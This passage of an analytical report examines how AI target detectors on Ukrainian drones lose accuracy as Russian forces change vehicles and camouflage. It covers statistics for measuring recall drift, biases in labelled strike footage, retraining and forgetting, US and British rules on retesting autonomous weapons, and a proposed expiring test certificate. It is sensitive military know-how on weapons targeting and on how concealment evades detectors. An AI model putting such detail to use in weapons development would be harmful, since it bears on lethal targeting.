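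The best window in weeks is the cube root of 2r(1 − r)/(nd²), where r is recall, n is the number of targets labelled each week and d is the weekly fall in recall. If recall fell by only half a point a week, the best window would be about six weeks and the typical error 2.8 points. If recall still fell by two points a week but the unit labelled 500 targets a week instead of 50, the best window would be little more than one week and the error would drop to about two points. Faster labelling reduces the effect of chance and lets the evaluator discard old data sooner.

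The calculation treats the 50 targets as independent. If they instead came from ten columns, and the detector tended to find or miss all the vehicles in a column together because of the light or the terrain, they would carry about as much information as ten independent targets. The best window would then grow to 4.3 weeks, and the typical error to 7.5 points. The same figures apply to any class of vehicle that makes up a fifth of the targets, if its recall is also near 0.8, so recall for each class is harder to keep current than overall recall.

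Late labels cause more error. If they arrive four weeks after the footage, recall has dropped by eight points since the newest labeled footage was recorded. The evaluator then gets the smallest error, 10.5 points, by pooling about 1.3 weeks of data. More labels would hardly help, because most of that error comes from the delay.

If the fall is steady, an evaluator can get a better estimate than the average by fitting a straight line to the weekly scores and reading off today's value. With 12 weeks of data, this gives a typical error of about 3.3 points. But the evaluator would have to be sure that the fall was steady. Suppose that recall was 0.8 for ten weeks, then dropped to 0.5 for the last two when the enemy fielded a new kind of armour. Ignoring chance variation, the 12-week average would be 0.75 and the straight line would give 0.62. A 2.5-week window would give 0.56, the closest to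 the true value of 0.5. Enemy adaptation can be abrupt, so the short window is safer for a unit that doesn't know which pattern it faces.

The evaluator also does not know d, which he would need to choose the window. Han, Huang and Wang, whose error bound has the same two parts, designed a method that does not require d. It compares the average from each window with the averages from shorter ones, and a gap too large to be due to chance is a sign that the older data are out of date. With 50 targets a week, the method would be slow to detect the gradual decline, because the chance error in a single week's score is 5.7 points, nearly three times the weekly fall. It would detect a sudden drop of 30 points at once.

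### Where software and vehicles differ

A malware author can change a program once, and every copy then carries the change. He can also test it against antivirus software before releasing it. An army has to alter each vehicle separately and test the change under fire, so malware should change faster than tanks do. Paint is a partial exception, though each truck must still be painted separately.

A target detector will not necessarily age more slowly than a malware detector. Drebin and MaMaDroid were research programs, and malware authors in 2015 had little reason to study them. Much of their decline probably came from ordinary change, as new versions of Android altered both harmful and harmless apps. *Moirae* attributes the decline of its baselines partly to such changes. Pendlebury and colleagues treat deliberate evasion as a separate problem, a "worst-case" form of drift. An enemy has a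 much stronger reason to defeat the specific detector that steers drones into its trucks. The monthly malware curves therefore give good reason to think that a random split overstates performance, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a battlefield detector will fail.

Malware researchers can also get labels for apps their classifier missed, because each app in AndroZoo is a complete file that dozens of antivirus programs can examine. On the battlefield, a vehicle enters the test set only if a drone filmed it and a person recognised it in the video. Active learning has the same weakness, because people label only the cases where the detector's scores are uncertain. If a tank under a steel shell scores low for every class, nobody is asked to label it.

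Effective camouflage can therefore keep vehicles out of the test set meant to measure its effect. The detector in the earlier example finds 90% of standard vehicles and 40% of modified ones, so its true recall is 0.65 when half the vehicles are modified. If the people who label the footage also overlook half of the modified vehicles, only a third of the vehicles in the test set are modified, and the measured recall is 0.73. A shorter window or more labels from the same people looking at the same video would not correct this error, but wrecks, captured vehicles or ground reports could reveal it.

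## Ukraine's data and retraining system

Malware researchers could retrain their classifiers every month because new labelled samples kept arriving. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has built the closest military equivalent, in which drones film Russian vehicles, people label the footage and developers train models on it. The fullest public description is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. Much of the other public information about the system comes from the ministry itself.

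Suppose a Russian workshop starts building buggies with a frame of steel cable around the crew, and the first ones reach the front on 1 June.

### Filming and labelling a new vehicle

Ukrainian drones send video to Vezha, a streaming service within Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian units a shared map of enemy positions. Several operators can watch one stream and log what they see, such as a tank's position or an artillery strike. Avengers, a group of image-recognition models, also searches the streams. Volunteers started the project in 2022, and their team later became part of the ministry.

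The ministry claims that Avengers analyses over 100,000 streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) gives only 50,000 streams, perhaps from an older ministry statement. Neither article explains how the ministry measured the 70%. If it compared Avengers with what human operators logged, and they logged 80% of the targets in view, Avengers may have found as few as 56% of the targets in view. The ministry also reported 70% in 2025. Retraining may have kept the detection rate steady while Russian vehicles changed, or the ministry may have repeated an old number.

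On 1 June no Avengers model has trained on the new buggy, so a person will probably have to spot it. Vezha's software ranks streams by how much is happening in them and puts flights over nearly empty fields at the bottom. This saves time during a large assault. But if the software doesn't recognise a few buggies driving through a quiet sector, they will be in the streams people watch least.

Labellers then draw boxes around the buggy in the footage. The ministry had too few staff for this work, so it used volunteers and private companies. The Avengers team therefore wrote common rules on matters such as resolution, season and metadata.

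Someone also has to decide how to label the buggy. ZIR is a Ukrainian kit that adds target recognition to strike drones. The published list of types it recognises includes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and armoured vehicles, but not buggies. If half the labellers call the new vehicle a car and half call it an armoured vehicle, the network learns to give each label a score of about 0.5. A detector that reports only scores above 0.6 would then miss the buggy even after training on hundreds of pictures of it.

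### Who can train on the data

The labelled pictures go into what the Avengers team calls a universal military dataset. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that Ukrainian and allied companies could train models on millions of drone videos without taking copies away, according to DroneXL, a trade blog that drew on a New York Times report. The first Ukrainian companies have signed licences to use Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform for training on labelled footage, and companies from partner countries can also join. Applicants must show that they have no ties to Russia, do no business there or in occupied territory, and are not under sanctions.

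Avengers Labs offers five million frames showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. That is about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, or about 1,400 hours if labellers marked one frame per second. The 100,000 monthly streams would total nearly 17,000 hours if they averaged ten minutes each. People therefore label a small part of what the drones film, and their choice of footage determines what the models can learn.

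The ministry runs a separate environment for aerial targets, the Brave1 Dataroom. DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* (2026) describes its ordinary and thermal images of drones, which different sensors recorded in varied weather and at different times of day. The American software company Palantir built the Dataroom with the ministry and other Ukrainian bodies, mainly to help interceptors find Shahed-type drones. A developer working on the jet-powered Geran-4 would therefore use the Dataroom, while one working on the buggy would use Avengers Labs.

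The Insider's *General AI* (2026) quotes Fedorov as saying in May that partners train their models on data from a modern war and, in return, Ukraine gets new autonomous systems sooner.

### Small models and small datasets

If the labellers have marked 500 frames of the buggy in a dataset of five million, only one frame in 10,000 shows it, so the new vehicle rarely comes up when a model trains on the whole dataset. The Avengers team and outside developers instead train many small models, each for one kind of footage, such as video from a particular drone. A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its own drone's altitude, camera and resolution. If that leaves 20,000 frames, including all 500 of the buggy, one frame in 40 shows the vehicle.

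Small models also run on the cheap chips that fit into expendable drones, and developers can retrain them quickly. Ukrainian developers told CSIS that specialised models are much more accurate on drone footage than a single large one, though the study gives no accuracy scores. But an army with 20 specialised models has to retrain and check all 20 to cover one new type of buggy.

In 2022 the team labelled a large dataset of footage from fixed cameras along Ukraine's main roads, where Russian columns were then driving. After Russian forces retreated from the north that spring, combat settled into a more conventional front, and both the footage and the models trained on it became less useful. Drone footage showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes and resolutions, so the team had to change its approach.

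### Checking the model and loading it onto drones

The team keeps a validation dataset that does not overlap with the training data. For a given Russian tank, it includes different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. This is better practice than splitting the data at random, and it would let the team report recall separately for tanks under nets.

The set can test a model on the new buggy only after somebody adds pictures of it. If the 500 frames come from ten clips and the team withholds two for testing, the measured recall for the buggy depends on only two scenes. If both clips show buggies crossing open ground at noon, the score is weak evidence of how well the model detects buggies at dusk.

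Manufacturers can also test products with military experts at Iron Range, a ministry testing ground. It ran more than 550 tests in its first year, or about ten a week. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian army officer, writes in *Adaptation War* (2025), written for the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, that software updates often occur daily. If so, that is far too few tests to cover every update.

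Updates take longer to reach drones in storage. A drone that spends three weeks in a depot and isn't updated before launch flies with a model at least three weeks old.

The developers also encrypt the drones' onboard software. According to CSIS, an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes its software much slower to copy. This matters because a Russian workshop with a working copy of the model could test disguises on it, whereas whoever painted the striped trucks was probably guessing.

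### How long the steps take

| Step | Published time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Film the new vehicle | None found | – |
| Collect enough examples | About a week | Sound recordings of a new drone or weapon, for Zvook's microphones |
| Label them | None found | The ministry adds data daily, but gives no delay between filming and labelling |
| Retrain | None found | CSIS says only that developers retrain "frequently" |
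| Check | None found | – |
| Load onto drones | Often daily | All kinds of drone software updates, from Ryan's interviews |
| Fit the software to a new type of drone | Several weeks to a month | ZIR's kit, which needs manual adjustment for each new drone |

Zvook's one-week figure is the only one that starts when a new threat appears, and it ends before training is finished. Once the new model is ready, Zvook's developers can upgrade all the sensors remotely. Zvook probably collects examples faster than drones would film a rare buggy, because its fixed microphones listen continuously and a single Shahed may pass many of them in one night.

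A vehicle detector may not need many examples, since Fokkinga and colleagues got good scores with two dozen real photographs of each vehicle type. The slow steps are therefore more likely to be noticing the buggy, labelling it and checking the new model. The six weeks from labelling to fielding in the example of the two clocks is an assumption, and no published evidence confirms or contradicts it.

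### What "two weeks" and "three months" measure

Published estimates of how fast adaptation happens in Ukraine range from days to months. Ryan's estimates come from his interviews with Ukrainian military personnel in 2024 and 2025. He also advises Skydio, an American company that has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. His separate article, *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies*, gives his impression after his fifth research visit.

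The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) quotes Samuel Bendett of the American research organisation CNA and the war correspondent David Kirichenko. The six-week figure appears in a blog post, *the sprint battlefield*, which credits analysts at RUSI but does not name a report beside the number.

| Estimate | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, then two to three days for some categories by late 2024 | *the sprint battlefield*, crediting RUSI | Time Russia took to counter a Ukrainian innovation |
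| One to two weeks | SCSP (Ryan) | How often drone technology and tactics change |
| Two weeks to three months | CEPA (Bendett) | Cycle on which both sides develop new drones and defences |
| A few months, at times a few weeks | CEPA (Kirichenko) | Cycle of adaptation and countermeasure |
| Two to three months | SCSP (Ryan) | How often Russia changes its battlefield tactics |
| Six months | Ryan | Time after which it is "a different war" |

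The six-week figure may come from Patt's doubtful figure for the Excalibur shell, which he also credited to RUSI, but the blog applies it to Ukrainian innovations in general. If no report supports it, the figure is too weak to use for planning retraining.

Most of the estimates measure how often something new appears, which does not determine how long a weapon or a test score remains useful. A detector can remain useful for longer when the enemy makes frequent small changes than when it makes rare large ones. Suppose a detector's recall is 0.9 and its user needs at least 0.8. If Russia makes a small change every two weeks and each lowers recall by 0.01, the detector is good enough for 20 weeks. If Russia makes one large change every three months and it lowers recall by 0.15, the detector falls below the minimum after about 13 weeks.

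A single cycle length also hides differences in speed between kinds of change. A guest commentary published by RUSI cites the institute's recent finding that tactics and technology adapt faster than organisations do. Russia's response to Ukrainian interceptor drones was one of these faster changes. Ryan reports that Russian forces studied videos on social media, then flew their drones higher and painted them to be harder to spot. Publishing footage of successful interceptions therefore helps the enemy work out what to change.

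### Footage of the targets somebody found

According to DroneXL, the ministry's archive contains strike videos, surveillance footage and recordings of targets trying to escape. A strike video exists only if someone found the target, so the archive over-represents vehicles that are easy to find. A model tested on it will score higher than it would in combat.

Suppose half the buggies cross open fields and half keep to tree lines. Drones film, and people label, 40% of those in the open and 5% of those under trees. In the archive, 89% of the buggies are then in the open. After retraining, the model finds 85% of buggies in the open and 30% of those under trees. Its recall on the archive is

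0.89 × 0.85 + 0.11 × 0.30 = 0.79

but its recall on all the buggies is

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.58

If Russian crews notice that buggies driven under trees come back, more crews will drive under trees, and the gap between the two figures will grow.

Strike videos are also biased towards close-up views of targets. At 500 metres, an FPV camera with a 60-degree view and 720 pixels across covers a strip 577 metres wide, so a 3-metre buggy is about four pixels long. At 50 metres it is 37 pixels long. A model trained mostly on the last seconds of attacks would therefore follow a buggy well but have trouble finding it in the first place. The Avengers team partly compensates by concentrating on small objects in poor footage, which people find hardest to see.

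Delta also receives intercepted Russian communications and reports from soldiers and civilians, which could be used to estimate how much the drones miss. Suppose such reports mention 40 buggies in one sector, and drones filmed 15 of them. If the reports and the drones find buggies independently, the drones filmed about 38% of all the buggies there. If they filmed 60 in total, there were about 160. They probably aren't independent, since trees hide buggies from civilians as well as from cameras, so the drones' true share is probably lower. Even a rough estimate would show whether the archive is missing a tenth of the buggies or most of them.

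When many companies train models on one dataset, the models also share its gaps. If the archive has no examples of buggies under trees, all the models trained on it will probably miss them.

### Losing old skills

Retraining on new pictures can make a network worse at recognising objects it was trained on earlier. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on the pictures it is shown. If those pictures all show buggies, the adjustments can harm its ability to recognise tanks, and nothing in the training corrects the damage. Developers can limit this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, by mixing old pictures with the new ones, but that makes retraining slower.

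A unit might not notice such a loss for months if Russia is using few tanks, as in 2025. The unit would discover it when armour returned, for example under cover of fog.

To catch the loss beforehand, the evaluator has to retest every old class. Suppose the old model finds 90% of tanks and the new one 85%. With 100 tanks in the test set, the standard error of the difference is about five points if the two results are independent, so chance could easily explain the drop. With 400 tanks it is about 2.3 points, and the drop is clear enough to act on. Testing both models on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise, but a detector with eight classes would still need around 3,200 labelled targets, 400 for each class, that no developer has trained on. There seems to be no published measurement of how much Ukrainian models forget after an update.

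### Who tests the models

The ministry supplies the training data, owns the validation set and publishes the 70% figure. The figure may be right, but outsiders have no independent test result to compare it with. Brown and colleagues would advise replacing the validation data if developers use it to choose between models, but it is unclear how often the team replaces it.

Because the archive grows daily, a better test is possible. The ministry could run the current models on each new day's labelled clips before anyone trains on them, and record the scores. This would provide a time-ordered test every day, and a fall in recall on buggies might appear within days of the buggies' arrival. The test would still leave out vehicles that nobody had filmed or recognised.

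### Hit rates of 70 to 80%

The best-known figure for AI on Ukrainian drones comes from CSIS, which reports from interviews that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The operator selects a target and the software flies the drone into it. This helps mainly because the drone no longer depends on a pilot's signal that can be jammed in the last stretch. The drone does not need to recognise any type of vehicle, so the figure does not measure the effect of retraining.

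The comparison is also uncontrolled. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%, so the gain is much smaller for a good pilot. CSIS also writes that drones with autonomous navigation need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This doesn't confirm the hit rates, because it is nearly the same claim. A 12% success rate means an average of about eight drones per hit, and a 75% rate means 1.3.

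To measure what retraining adds, a unit would have to fly drones with the old and the new model under the same conditions, ideally choosing between them at random. Detecting a rise in success from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 flights with each model. The total of 2,500 is a quarter of the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024. Running both models on the same recorded video would be much cheaper but would test only recognition.

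### The sceptical assessment of June 2025, and what changed

Three months after the CSIS study, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". Its drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Russia's Lancet-3 had similar faults. In footage from January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both sides had put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and worked despite jamming.

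The complaint about 500 metres conflicts with CSIS, which says that recognition software works at 1 km on average in combat. Different cameras could explain this. At 1 km, a lens with a 10-degree view would make the 3-metre buggy 12 pixels long, compared with two pixels for the wide-angle camera, but it would show the operator much less of the ground. Both distances come from people who make or use such systems.

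The institute was more positive about data, and thought Delta and its video analysis could give Ukraine an advantage in training AI models. But it reported that Ukraine lacked computing power and specialists.

By mid-2026 Ukraine was using AI much more widely. Hornets were searching Russian supply roads with recognition software, and the ministry said that dozens of AI and computer-vision systems were in use on the front line, according to DefenseMirror. Avengers Labs and the Brave1 Dataroom gave companies access to training data that few could have collected themselves, and brought in foreign firms that had their own specialists. The ministry still described computer vision on every front-line drone as a goal, and The Economist reported that most combat drones had a human pilot. The institute's judgement about scale is therefore partly out of date. Its doubts about quality are harder to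 settle, because the evidence of improvement since then is mostly claims by the ministry and manufacturers, without test scores on moving or distant targets.

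## How military test rules treat a changed enemy

Ukraine does not appear to have published a rule on when a model needs a new test. The United States publishes such rules, and the main one is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack a target an operator has selected. It binds only American forces, but it directly addresses enemies who adapt.

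### What testers must show before a weapon enters service

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Department of Defense's 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not countermeasures, and it required tests to "ensure" that weapons would work. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the new wording a softer requirement in a 2023 CNAS commentary. He is right that the verb is softer, but no finite test could ensure that a weapon will work against an adaptive adversary.

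The added words about countermeasures make the standard more specific by requiring testers to include what the enemy is likely to do. But testers decide what is realistic on the date of the test, and in March 2024 few would have listed a tank inside a steel shed as a likely countermeasure.

Testers must also confirm that a weapon with AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This requirement is sensible when the enemy keeps adapting, because it tests the speed of reprogramming before it is needed. But the directive sets no deadline, so a developer who takes six weeks to retrain a model could argue that this is rapid.

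### When the enemy changes and the software does not

Suppose a drone's detector passes its tests in March. In April the enemy starts welding metal shells onto its tanks, and nobody changes the detector's software. Several parts of the directive might require a new test.

After a weapon's first operational test, any change to it must be tested to check that critical safety features still work. This rule does not apply when an enemy adds a steel shell to its tanks, because the weapon itself has not changed.

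The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if, among other things, the "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those considered in the first approval. This is the only part of the directive that makes a change in the enemy's response a reason for new approval, and on a plain reading it applies only to modified weapons.

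It also leaves out many weapons that enemy adaptation affects. If an operator selects every target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval, even if software finds and ranks the targets. An American counterpart of the Hornet would therefore be exempt if an operator chose among the trucks it flagged. So would an automatic gun that defends an occupied base against Shaheds under an operator's supervision.

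The monitoring rule comes closest to covering a changed enemy. It requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes to the design "or operational environment" that call for more tests. The directive does not define "operational environment", but American joint doctrine uses the term broadly enough to include the enemy, so a change in the enemy alone can trigger a retest.

However, those tests are meant to show that the weapon will still resist outside interference and avoid "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things the commander did not intend to hit. If enemy soldiers start riding in civilian vans and the software begins to flag every van, the rule applies. If the detector stops finding tanks because shells cover them, it hits nothing by mistake, so the rule probably does not apply. The directive's glossary has the same emphasis. It counts loss of function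 from decoys, jamming or other countermeasures as a failure, but defines minimising failure mainly as keeping unintended engagements to an acceptable level.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does a changed enemy alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before fielding | A weapon about to enter service | No, but the tests must include expected countermeasures |
| Tests after a change | A change to the system | No |
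| New senior approval | A substantially different modified version | No |
| Monitoring | A change in the design or the operational environment | Yes, if it raises the risk of hitting the wrong target |
| US legal review | Buying or modifying a weapon | No |

Commanders must also use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing. A commander arguably breaks this rule if he uses a detector against shelled tanks when its test set contained none, but he can't know that unless someone tells him what was in the test set.

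The Pentagon's general testing rules gave less help. The US National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a report on the Department of the Air Force, found that the Pentagon's main instruction on testing did not discuss AI and so offered only guiding principles. The Pentagon's independent test office issued a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024.

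Under the directive, that office sets the standards for collecting field data after a weapon enters service, and it decides which changed systems need further tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. The cut didn't change any test requirements, but it left fewer people to notice when one applied.

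### Legal reviews and Britain's rules

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, including Britain, to determine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a review whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. In both systems, the weapon owner's actions trigger the review, so new enemy vehicles do not lead to another one.

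This is a problem when the legal conclusion rests on a test score. The law requires soldiers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and the evidence that a weapon using image recognition can do this is largely statistical. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) gives the example of a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Callahan thinks testers should try a system on thousands of such ambiguous scenes, and calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient" because enemy tactics change. He works for Scale AI, which sells testing services, so he has an interest in frequent tests, but the argument doesn't depend on his authority. If lawyers approve a detector because it wrongly flagged one civilian truck in 200, and the enemy then moves its infantry into civilian trucks, the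 approval rests on an error rate measured before the enemy changed tactics.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI systems throughout their lives, not only at purchase. That coverage extends to a changed enemy if the people running a system treat the enemy as part of the conditions the system was approved for.

### Orders to move faster

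In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The 2023 version was still in force at the time, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, also requires testing systems for security and reliability.

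Hegseth then addressed slow approvals for counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September. The memo requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Reviewers should generally finish legal reviews within 10 days of getting the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy. Details may therefore differ in the final text.

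The memo is harder to apply when the enemy's drones change. When Russia replaced propellers with jet engines, Ukraine's microphones stayed the same, as did their configuration and use. Someone could ask for another review only if the new drone counted as a material change. The memo also tells officials to reuse existing approvals and test results for commanders who face the same threat, so someone has to check that the threat is the same.

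If tests show a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while longer paperwork continues. These limits exist because the paperwork is unfinished, but officials could also limit approvals in this way when test results are likely to go out of date.

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A memo issued the same day directs a small Pentagon office to design a purchasing process that stresses rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. That authority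 would bring testers closer to the units and their data, but the organisation that wants to field a weapon would also judge it.

More weapons may also come under the rule on senior approval. In April the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine under which AI could start an action while a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

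### Whether to retest every update

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, argues that the Pentagon's test system suits software that gets a new version every couple of years. AI updates may come in "hours and days", he says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, and a model without updates will "go stale". He doubts that every wartime update should go back to a central test facility. He suggests training people in each unit to test AI and giving them a uniform patch to show they are qualified. He also warns that competition with China could tempt the Pentagon to cut testing short, and that weapons would then fail in battle.

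The National Academies committee saw the same conflict. It wrote that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would probably cause unnecessary delays. But it also wrote that retraining a model in the field requires regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check that the update has not broken what already worked.

Regression tests on stored pictures can be automatic and quick. They can show that a model can no longer recognise tanks, but not how well it recognises a vehicle missing from those pictures. Josh Wallin, who wrote a CNAS report on AI testing, gave an example of how testing in simulation can mislead. A program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. When it flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same manoeuvres that had impressed its developers in the simulator.

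The choice depends on how long the test takes and how harmful a bad update would be. Suppose a good update raises recall by g and a faulty one costs h, with a chance q that the update is faulty. The update stays useful for L weeks before the enemy changes again. A test takes T weeks and catches every fault. If the unit tests first, its expected gain, in recall times weeks, is

(1 − q) × g × (L − T)

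If it fields the update at once and does not notice a fault, the expected gain is

[(1 − q) × g − q × h] × L

Testing first is better when

T/L < qh / [(1 − q)g]

With a one-in-ten chance of a fault, a gain of 20 percentage points and a loss of 30, the right-hand side is 0.03/0.18, or one sixth. If the update will be useful for 12 weeks, a test of up to two weeks is worth the wait. If it will be useful for three weeks, the test has to finish within three and a half days.

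Suppose a faulty update would also cause strikes on civilian cars, and a commander counts that as ten times worse than losing the 20-point gain. The right-hand side then rises to 1.1, and testing first is better however long it takes. Shanahan's timeline of hours and days may therefore suit an update that improves how a drone follows a truck its operator has chosen, but it is much less suitable for one that changes which cars count as military. Wallin similarly complained that the Pentagon risks slowing everything down by testing very different systems in the same way.

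Waiting for the test is also risky, because the unit meanwhile keeps using the old model, which nobody has measured against the new enemy either. The old model's certificate is still valid, but its recall may already have fallen by more than a faulty update would reduce it. A unit can reduce both risks by giving the update to a few crews first, since they can notice a serious fault and withdraw the update within days.

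### A test certificate with a date

A commander who has to choose between the old model and the new one needs to know what each test covered. The Pentagon already requires something similar for software that its developers write with AI. Since 8 September 2026 they have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For a target detector, a useful certificate would also describe the enemy. With invented figures, it might look like this:

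| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Software and sensor | Version 14, daylight camera, 300 to 600 metres up |
| Footage collected | 1 to 28 February, two sectors |
| Enemy configurations covered | Plain armour (found 138 of 150), armour with cages (87 of 100), trucks (129 of 150), motorcycles (71 of 100) |
| Overall recall | 0.85 (425 of 500) |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 4 of 800 |
| Not tested | Steel shells, buggies, soldiers on foot, fog |
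| Expiry date | 11 April |
| Events that void it earlier | New software or camera; more than 5% of targets in an untested configuration; enemy troops in civilian vehicles; capture of a working copy of the software; a failed check on fresh targets |
| Who samples new data | A team outside both the developer and the drone unit |

The certificate expires six weeks after the last footage was recorded. Counting from the day it is signed would let slow paperwork delay the expiry date. If labelling and scoring take until 14 March, the unit has four weeks left. Six weeks is a judgement, but the first steel shells spread from one town to three regions in about five weeks.

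An expiry date protects the user against enemy changes that nobody has noticed, while voiding events end the certificate early when someone notices a change. Voiding events need thresholds, because if a single photograph of an odd tank voided the certificate, the enemy could take a weapon out of use by parading one. A first photograph should instead prompt the sampling team to look for more. If 5% of targets are in an untested configuration and the detector finds none of them, a recall of 0.85 on the rest still gives an overall recall of about 0.81.

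Civilian vehicles need a stricter rule. If enemy troops start using them, the count of 4 in 800 no longer shows how dangerous the detector is, and the legal review may have relied on that count. After expiry, the unit could keep flying but have an operator examine every target, as he might have done before anyone trusted the software. Commanders are more likely to respect an expiry date that slows them down than one that takes away the weapon.

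The sampling team has to be independent because the developer wants a good score and the drone unit wants to keep its weapon. Shanahan's qualified testers could do the sampling if they reported to someone other than the unit's commander. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) also recommends testing the monitors themselves, by deliberately making a model fail and checking that the monitor detects it. For this certificate, someone could secretly add footage of vehicles that the detector is known to miss to the sample and see whether the team raises an alarm.

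### A retest trigger from 43 targets

The check on fresh targets can be small if it only has to catch a large fall. Suppose that the certified recall is 0.85 and the commander wants to know if it has dropped to 0.70. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of catching the drop. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, the normal approximation gives the number of targets as

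n = [1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)]² / (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 42.1

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of catching the drop. Rounding up gives 43 targets, and the team raises the alarm if the detector misses 11 or more. An exact calculation shows that this rule gives a false alarm 4.9% of the time and catches the drop 79% of the time, so the approximation is close.

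The team can stop as soon as it counts the eleventh miss. If recall has collapsed to 0.40, that takes about 18 targets on average. Smaller falls take far more data:

| Recall has fallen from 0.85 to | Fresh targets needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 342 |
| 0.75 | 91 |
| 0.70 | 43 |
| 0.60 | 16 |

A passed check is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. The check would probably catch a fall to 0.70 but could easily miss a fall to 0.80. It also measures only the overall figure. To track performance on plain armour, caged armour, trucks and motorcycles separately, the team would need a sample of similar size for each.

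Repeating the check raises the risk of a false alarm. A team that drew a new sample every week for 12 weeks would have a 45% chance of at least one, even if recall had stayed at 0.85. After the first alarm, the team should therefore draw a second sample, and operators should supervise the system more closely in the meantime. The 43 targets must also be independent, so vehicles from a single column count for much less.

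### Why 43 labels are hard to get

Labelling 43 pictures would take less than an hour, but collecting them would take much longer because the targets have to be recent, confirmed, and chosen without the detector's help. In late 2025, photographs confirmed fewer than eight lost Russian vehicles a day. At that rate, collecting 43 examples of a new kind of armour that made up a tenth of the losses would take nearly eight weeks, which is longer than the example certificate lasts.

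Wrecks are also the wrong sample, because the check must include vehicles the detector missed. One way to find those is to have people watch all of a random selection of video. If a Russian vehicle appears once in every two hours of that video, finding 43 takes 86 hours of watching. Finding 43 of a type that makes up a tenth of the vehicles takes 860 hours. Even that sample will lack the best-hidden vehicles.

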